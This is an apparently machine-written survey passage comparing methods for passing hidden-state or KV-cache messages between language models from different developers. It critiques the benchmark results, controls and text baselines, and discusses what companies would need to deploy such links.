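The column for the answering model alone shows that text messages from weak models often did harm. The Vision Wormhole's largest gains over text came where the text team did much worse than its answerer alone. With the Vision Wormhole, every team scored within four points of its answerer alone, whichever model sent the messages, though both teams in which Gemma answered still did worse than Gemma alone. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that their channel is more robust. It could also mean that the messages, whether helpful or harmful, have little effect on the answering model.

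Results with a stronger answerer fit the second explanation. When Gemma 4B was paired with Qwen3-VL-8B, the pair averaged 75.4% with text and 71.8% with the Vision Wormhole. Most of the loss came from two mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, where it amounted to a difference of about ten problems.

Giving the receiver a message about a different problem can separate the explanations. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this in another system, where Qwen3 models pass on their caches. On a set of mathematics problems, messages raised the 4B model's accuracy by 15 points, but messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3, so only the other 6.7 points depended on the message's information about the problem at hand.

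Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on next-token predictions, though not on benchmark accuracy. They measured how far the receiver's prediction was from the one it made after reading the text itself:

| Direction | Correct message | Message about another text | Map fitted on mismatched anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 1.86 | 6.34 | 5.41 |

Some content therefore gets through, and this depends on a correct map. Much more goes wrong from Qwen to Gemma than from Gemma to Qwen. In a second test, Qwen read 17 questions with their answers and sent Gemma a message, and Gemma had to pick the answer to one of the questions. Gemma was right 36% of the time, about the same as with a text message (34%) and well above chance (6%).

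Fine detail is preserved less well. When Gemma used the Vision Wormhole to send itself messages about only two questions and answers, it picked the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 91% for text messages. With 65 questions and answers, it scored 27% with the Vision Wormhole and 3% with text, but the text messages had a strict length limit. Liu and colleagues also averaged the vectors in each message for 1,000 image captions and fitted a map between Qwen's averages and Gemma's. The map raised CKA from 0.26 to 0.84, but its top-1 accuracy was only 10%, even on the captions used to fit it.

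Other controls show that the gains do not come simply from using the image input. When the receiver got the sender's text as a picture of the words, average accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than with ordinary text in the two teams tested. The comparison with LatentMAS-Hybrid, an earlier method for exchanging vectors, is less fair. LatentMAS-Hybrid solved at most 0.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with Gemma and Qwen, compared with 79% for the Vision Wormhole, but its answers were limited to 256 tokens, while the Vision Wormhole was allowed 2,048.

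The experiments also provide little evidence of how much translating a message twice lowers performance. With two models, one can be the reference, so a message needs only one fitted map. Only the team of four had to send messages through a third model's space, and it scored about the same as the other teams in which Qwen 2B answered.

Two companies could fit the maps while revealing little to each other, which may be the most useful feature for them. Each could train a codec on its own model in private. They would then only need to exchange their codecs' vectors for a few hundred agreed texts, without sharing any weights.

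## Latent messages between models from different developers

The Vision Wormhole connects several developers' models through a shared space. Most other researchers have started with a single pair of models, so the link only has to suit those two. There was little evidence that the receiving model used the messages sent over the first such links. By autumn 2026, one such link carried enough information for the receiver to answer questions it got only through the link, though sending the question as text usually worked better.

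### Why a running model's state is harder to translate

A passage's embedding is a single vector, and its translation only has to pass the retrieval test. A running language model's state is much larger. According to *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026), Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values per token, and each key or value contains 128 numbers. That makes 73,728 numbers per token, so the key-value cache of a 200-token message contains almost 15 million numbers.

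Even models from the same family usually need a translation. Khare gave several Qwen3 models the untranslated cache of another Qwen3 model whose cache has the same shape. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 91% with its own cache to 39% with the 4B model's. The 4B model's accuracy fell only from 87% to 83% with the 8B model's cache, but the 0.6B and 1.7B models scored at chance with each other's.

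Models from different developers also usually split text differently. *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (Yun, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The unbelievable result." Qwen3 splits it into four tokens, while Ministral-3, from the French company Mistral, splits it into six because it cuts "unbelievable" into "unbel", "iev" and "able". As in distillation across tokenizers, Yun and colleagues pair tokens at shared boundaries. A receiver token that doesn't end at one gets the sender's vector from the last shared boundary, so when Qwen3 sends to Ministral-3, "unbel" and "iev" both get the vector for "The". When they instead paired tokens in order, first with first and second with second, Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems with Ministral's cache fell from 63% to 7%.

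The layers do not correspond one to one either. Yun and colleagues match layers by relative depth. For each receiver layer, they combine the matching sender layer with the ones four above and four below it. When they used only the matching layer, the same accuracy was 46%.

The receiver also has to compute with the result. For each new token, an attention layer compares a query q with every stored key kⱼ and averages the stored values with the weights

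wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of a key. Suppose that two earlier tokens have scores of 2 and 0 inside the exponentials. Their weights are then 0.88 and 0.12. If an error in translating the first key lowers its score to 0, both weights become 0.5, and every later layer works with the wrong mixture. Small errors in the wrong direction can therefore do more damage than larger ones elsewhere. Yun and colleagues found that a method based on ridge regression came closer to the receiver's own cache than their method did, but distorted the receiver's attention more.

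### An early link with one vector

Yang and Eshraghian (2025), in *Direct Semantic Communication Between Large Language Models via Vector Translation*, avoided most of these problems by sending a single vector. They trained a translator between Meta's Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, whose hidden states both have 4,096 numbers. Llama read a full prompt, such as a request to explain machine learning and give examples from industry. Mistral received only the words "machine learning" and the translated vector v, which they blended into its hidden state h in the last three layers, at the last three tokens:

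h′ = 0.7h + 0.3v

Without the vector, Mistral gave a textbook definition. With it, Mistral described applications in healthcare, online shopping and manufacturing, which is what Llama's prompt had asked for.

This is encouraging but very weak evidence. Yang and Eshraghian tested only five topics and did not insert a vector from the wrong topic to see whether any vector would have changed the answer. They also did not compare the link with a text message on a scored task. Their main figure, an average cosine of 0.54 between translated and true vectors, is little evidence of what the receiver can do with the translated vectors. Translation worked better from Llama to Mistral than in the other direction, and they conclude from this that general-purpose models have more transferable representations than models trained to follow instructions, but a single pair of models cannot support that conclusion.

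### Translating a whole cache from Mistral to Qwen

*See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, first version June 2026) presents a method for translating the sender's whole cache. A transformer rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the translator undoes the sender's rotation before translating the keys and applies the receiver's rotation afterwards. It uses a separate small two-layer network for each group of keys and each group of values in the receiver, which comes to about 300 million weights for Qwen3-4B.

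Most of Chen and colleagues' experiments connect Qwen models of different sizes, but one connects Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B. In the first 30,000 training steps, the translator learned to reproduce Qwen's own cache for the same text, using a pool of 500,000 examples. It then trained for another 2,000 steps so that Qwen would write correct solutions to 10,335 questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), the algebra problems in MATH, and ARC-Challenge. The researchers do not report how much computing time this took.

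They tested the link in two ways. In one, Qwen could see the question as well as Mistral's message. In the other, it saw only the message. The text baseline was a message that Mistral wrote itself. The last three tasks in the table played no part in training:

| Task | Qwen alone, with question | Text, with question | Vectors, with question | Text, no question | Vectors, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
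| GSM8K | 82.4% | 72.3% | 90.4% | 62.2% | 65.0% |
| MATH-500 | 44.2% | 46.2% | 79.6% | 34.6% | 54.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.2% | 78.3% | 91.3% | 75.4% | 77.1% |
| MMLU-Redux | 65.0% | 66.0% | 74.5% | 61.5% | 55.7% |
| MedQA | 47.7% | 54.2% | 62.0% | 51.8% | 41.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0% | 75.2% | 83.8% | 74.6% | 73.0% |

The most impressive result, a gain of 35 points on MATH-500 when Qwen could see the question, is also the hardest to interpret. Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters all scored between 44 and 49% on this task alone. Such similar scores suggest that something other than ability limited them, perhaps a cap on answer length. In a smaller sample across all six tasks, Qwen3-4B wrote about 1,000 tokens per answer alone and about 400 with messages from other Qwen models. The second stage of training may simply have taught it, through the translator, to write shorter solutions.

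Another experiment suggests that the message matters little when the receiver has the question. Chen and colleagues sent Qwen3-4B its own cache with most of it set to zero. With the question and only 10 of the cache's 288 groups, the model solved 88% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 92% with the full cache. Whether the 10 groups were chosen carefully or at random made no difference. Without the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups.

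Hiding the question from Qwen is therefore the better test, and here the link clearly works. Qwen solved 65% of the GSM8K problems without being given their text, so the translation must have preserved much of each problem. But the text baseline in this test is weak, because Mistral had to write a message about the question when forwarding the question itself would have been simpler. Qwen alone, given the question, beat the translated cache on five of the six tasks.

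### Fitting a link without training on answers

Yun and colleagues use a stricter text baseline, in which the receiver reads the original prompt. Their method, HeteroFold, connects Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-14B in all six directions. For each receiver layer, they fit one fixed linear map for keys and one for values on 1,600 prompts.

The maps are not ordinary ridge regressions. When a prediction is imperfect, least squares plays safe and makes the predicted values vary too little. If the correlation between two quantities is 0.5, for example, predictions of one from the other have only half of its true spread. HeteroFold restores the spread with the map

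A = S^(−1/2) R T^(1/2)

Here S and T are the covariance matrices of the sender's and receiver's features. The first factor gives the sender's features equal variance and removes their correlations, R is an orthogonal map fitted by Procrustes, and the last factor gives the result the variances and correlations of the receiver's own features. For messages from Ministral to Llama, replacing a ridge map with this one raised accuracy on GSM8K from 5% to 63%. A further adjustment makes the receiver's attention weights and outputs resemble those produced when it reads the text. This made little difference on GSM8K but raised the score from 41 to 50 on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions about several documents.

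The table compares the receiver's scores when it reads the prompt itself with its scores when it gets the translated cache. QuALITY consists of questions about long articles.

| Sender → receiver | GSM8K: text / vectors | HotpotQA: text / vectors | QuALITY: text / vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral → Qwen | 90 / 89 | 56 / 53 | 71 / 76 |
| Ministral → Llama | 86 / 63 | 58 / 50 | 75 / 79 |
| Llama → Qwen | 90 / 71 | 56 / 49 | 71 / 63 |
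| Llama → Ministral | 95 / 72 | 65 / 39 | 83 / 72 |
| Qwen → Ministral | 95 / 77 | 65 / 43 | 83 / 66 |
| Qwen → Llama | 86 / 55 | 58 / 38 | 75 / 63 |

These are the best results so far for caches translated between models from different developers, but they are worse than text in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Both exceptions are on QuALITY, with Ministral, the largest of the three models, as the sender. In those cases, Qwen and Llama did better with Ministral's cache than when they read the article themselves, so the cache presumably contained some of the larger model's understanding. Performance drops more on mathematics, perhaps because a single wrong number makes the whole answer wrong.

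Yun and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' method between models from different developers, with the same 1,600 prompts. From Ministral to Qwen, it solved only 15% of the GSM8K problems, even with matched tokens. The original had far more training data, so this is not a fair test of it, but the result suggests that the method needs a lot of data.

In a final test, groups of three or four models, each holding a private fact, discussed a problem for 15 rounds. On average, 11.5% of the models' answers were right before the discussion, 29.2% after a discussion in text and 30.6% after one using HeteroFold. The majority vote was right on 18 of the 65 problems with text and on 19 with HeteroFold, so the two methods did about equally well. With HeteroFold, the models still wrote each message in words before passing on its cache, so the method only saved the receiver some reading.

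### Names and numbers

In *XBridge* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one model read a document and another answered questions about it using only translated vectors. The second model often picked up the general situation but not the names and numbers, and its answers scored only about 30 out of 100 on F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. Two documents that differ only in a person's name can have very similar vectors, but the second model has to give the exact name.

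XBridge solves this by also sending the document's tokens, converted to the receiver's vocabulary, so the vectors supplement the text instead of replacing it. Four added attention layers give the receiver access to the sender's final hidden states as it processes the text. These layers have 264 million trainable weights, and training them on 587 examples took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

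Yang and colleagues emphasise that XBridge beats a baseline in which the sender writes to the receiver in text. But XBridge passes on the entire document, so the fairer comparison is with a receiver that reads the entire document. These are the average F1 scores over seven tasks:

| Sender → receiver | Message written by sender | Full document as text | XBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B → Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 55.2 | 63.2 |
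| Mistral-7B → Qwen2.5-7B | 44.1 | 55.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama-3.1-8B | 47.6 | 61.2 | 61.9 |

The advantage shrinks to between 1 and 10 points. Some of this remaining advantage may come from the training examples, which were drawn from the same seven kinds of task, while the receiver that read the full document had no such training. Training the added layers with a message that carries no information would be needed to measure how much.

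### A constant message

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *LatComm*. The sender reads a document before anyone asks a question about it. At each of 16 to 26 pairs of layers, a small trained network compresses the sender's token vectors into 32 vectors of 256 numbers. For most pairs of models, the packet is at most 384 KiB, however long the document is. The receiver gets the question but not the document, and reads the packet through added attention layers. Since the compressed vectors do not belong to particular tokens, the method does not require matching the two tokenizers.

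The two language models stay frozen, and training again has two stages. The receiver first has to reproduce two million passages from their packets alone. The added layers then train on 282,441 multiple-choice questions from 12 datasets.

For the control, Lin and colleagues averaged the packets of 2,048 documents and attached this one average packet to every question, in training as well as in testing. The added layers could still learn how to answer such questions, but they could learn nothing about the document at hand. The figures are average accuracies on the 12 datasets, in per cent:

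| Sender → receiver | Constant message | LatComm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.25 | 64.91 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.25 | 65.80 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Gemma-3-1B | 54.04 | 59.00 | 5.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B → Llama-3.2-1B | 60.62 | 64.08 | 3.5 |

Before training and without a message, the receiver, Google's Gemma, scored 28.0%, close to chance. LatComm raised this by 31 points using messages from an Alibaba model. The constant message alone raised it by 26 points, so only the other 5 depended on the packet's information about the document.

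The gain was nearly the same for the Qwen receiver (5.6 points) and the Gemma receiver (5.0 points), so connecting models from different developers seems to have reduced it only slightly, if at all. However, most of these configurations ran only once, and the receivers differ in how much they could gain. A model that sent packets to itself (first row) gained only 4.7 points, which may be a more informative comparison. The main obstacle in this system is probably compressing the document and reading it back, rather than any mismatch between different developers' models.

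LatComm lacks a good text baseline for the Gemma receiver. This version of Gemma was not trained to follow instructions, and it scored 27.7% when it read the documents as text, no better than without them. Lin and colleagues could have trained it on the same questions with the documents given as text. The small Qwen receiver could make some use of text, scoring 51.4% without any training on the tasks. Even the constant message scored higher than that, which again shows how much the training contributes.

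On QuALITY's long articles, Gemma did worse with the real packet (31.8%) than with the constant one (35.5%). An article of almost 6,000 tokens may be too much for a packet of this size, especially since the passages in the first stage had at most 1,024 tokens. The Qwen receiver with a 4B sender did better, at 43.1% compared with 39.5%. It also answered all the questions about an article three times faster than when it read the article again for each question.

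### A message from the wrong example

A more common control is a message about something else, as in Zhang and Emu's experiment. In LatComm, with the 4B sender, the Qwen receiver scored 65.4% with the right packet and 45.6% with a packet from another document. That difference suggests a benefit of about 20 points, four times the benefit suggested by the comparison with the constant message.

The two controls differ because the receiver has learned to rely on its messages, so a wrong one misleads it. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect with two copies of Dream-7B, a model that writes by repeatedly revising a whole answer. They gave each copy one of the two facts needed for a science question. The receiver was right 72.6% of the time without a message, 80.8% with the right one and 46.8% with one about another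 question. The 34-point gap between the right and wrong messages shows that the receiver uses their content, though the right message improves accuracy by only 8 points over no message.

### *J-Comm* and 198 difficult questions

*J-Comm* uses the vocabulary as a common reference instead of training a translator for the pair. The sender, Qwen3-8B, reasons without writing anything down. At each step, it blends the embeddings of its likeliest next tokens and takes the blend as its next input. *J-Comm* sends the proportions of the blend, and the receiver applies them to its own embeddings. If Qwen blends 70% "dog" with 30% "cat", Llama-3.2-3B receives

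0.7 · E(dog) + 0.3 · E(cat)

rescaled to the usual length, where E is Llama's own embedding table. If Llama lacks one of the tokens, it gets the average of the pieces into which its tokenizer would split that token.

The second part of the message describes a hidden state from the middle of Qwen. Each model has a direction for every token, and the hidden state's reading along that direction indicates how strongly the state inclines the model to use the token later. *J-Comm* measures Qwen's hidden state along these directions and sends the 32 highest readings. Llama then builds a vector with the same readings along its own directions and adds it to its hidden state. The directions have to be estimated for each model from sample texts, but the two models' coordinates don't need to match.

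The test between developers used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Llama always saw the question. The results are averages over three runs:

| What Llama received with the question | Correct answers out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 |
| A plan written by Qwen | 73 |
| Blended embeddings only | 71 |
| Blended embeddings and readings | 75 |
| Blended embeddings, with readings from another question | 69 |

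If two methods are equally good but disagree on 40 of the questions, their scores will typically differ by around √40, or about 6 questions, by chance. Averaging over runs makes each score more stable, but the scores still depend on which 198 questions are in the set. So the lead of 2 over text is no evidence that vectors are better, and the lead of 6 over shuffled readings is only weak evidence that the readings help.

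Llama's gain of 35 correct answers over no message is far too large to be luck, but it may overstate what Llama learned from Qwen. Guessing would give about 50 correct answers, and Llama got only 40 without a message, presumably because answers that were cut off or lacked a clear choice counted as wrong. Some of the gain may therefore come from Llama finishing more of its answers. The control shuffled only the readings, so it does not measure how much of the gain depends on the blended embeddings coming from the right question.

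The comparison with text also favours the vectors in one respect, because Qwen could write at most 4,096 tokens of text but could take up to 32,768 silent steps before sending vectors. *J-Comm* also sent longer messages between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, where it beat text by 17 questions on the same set.

### Using a link for new tasks

A company would rarely want a link that works for only a dozen known tasks, but Gazzaev and colleagues found no detectable benefit when they reused their links on other kinds of task without retraining. Both agents were copies of the same model, so differences between developers' models cannot explain the failure. The sender's message encoder had learned to preserve what one task required, such as the label of an answer, and the receiver had learned to use that information.

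Chen and colleagues' link transferred better but lost its advantage over text on the three tasks it had not trained on, where Mistral's vectors did 2 to 11 points worse than its text messages when Qwen could not see the question. LatComm also fell behind text on three new reading tests. The Qwen receiver with a 4B sender scored 49.8%, compared with 65.1% when it read the text instead. The right packet still did 6 points better than the constant one, so the packets remained informative, but much of what the added layers had learned did not transfer.

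HeteroFold probably generalizes best to new tasks. Yun and colleagues fitted it only on mathematics problems and HotpotQA, but it also worked on QuALITY, science questions and general knowledge. This may be because they fitted it to reproduce the receiver's normal response to a text, without using correct answers. HeteroFold did poorly on questions about long conversations, where Ministral scored 52 when it read the conversation and only 18 with Qwen's translated cache.

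### What two companies would need

All of these links require access to the internals of both models. Someone has to read the sender's hidden states or cache, or at least its next-token probabilities, and insert vectors into the receiver. Lin and colleagues state that LatComm cannot be used with models available only through a text interface, which is how companies usually sell access to their closed models. Customers can send text, images or files and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens, but they cannot load a cache from elsewhere. Companies that also offer embeddings usually return only one final vector per text, from a separate model.

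Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (2024) and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (2025), two common protocols for connecting agents, carried text, files and structured data when first published. A developer could send vectors as a file, but neither protocol specified how the receiving model should use them. The developers of the two models would have to agree on this themselves, including the layers, the number format and the exact version of each model.

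The two companies would also need a set of texts that both are willing to process. How much else they have to share depends on the method. For HeteroFold, the sender's company could compute caches for about 2,000 agreed prompts and hand them over, and the receiver's company could do the rest alone. J-Comm requires even less sharing, since each company can estimate its own model's directions and they only have to match their lists of tokens. LatComm would require closer cooperation. In its first stage, the error has to pass back through the receiver to train the sender's compressors, so one company would need both models, or the two would have to exchange error signals throughout training.

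Sharing caches may itself be sensitive because they record in detail how a model processes text. Gazzaev and colleagues also warn that vectors can contain private information even though nobody can read them. A company that screens outgoing text for confidential material would need another way to screen caches.

The size of the messages also matters. For a text of 32,768 tokens, HeteroFold transferred Qwen's cache to Ministral in 0.5 seconds, while Ministral needed 5.2 seconds to read the text. But the two models ran on graphics cards joined by a very fast direct connection, and the 0.5 seconds leaves out the time Qwen needed to read the text first. At 16 bits per number, Qwen3-4B's cache for such a text takes up about 4.8 GB. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take almost 40 seconds, much longer than Ministral needed to read the text. A LatComm packet would take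 a few thousandths of a second, which makes fixed-size messages more plausible between companies, provided they can hold enough information.

Finally, the companies would have to maintain the link. Chen and colleagues' method needs a new translator for every new pair of models, though a hub space reduces this work. In LatComm, a new sender or receiver requires new compressors, added layers and packets, so replacing the sender makes every stored packet useless. Refitting can be quick, as XBridge's ten minutes of training suggest, but the companies would have to do it before the new model goes into service.

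If a new version is only a fine-tuned copy of the old one, the old link may keep working for a while because both versions come from the same pretrained weights. The companies would still have to test the link on agreed texts after every update, since a receiver that gets badly translated vectors may still write fluent answers. Each company would also have to tell the other before changing its model.
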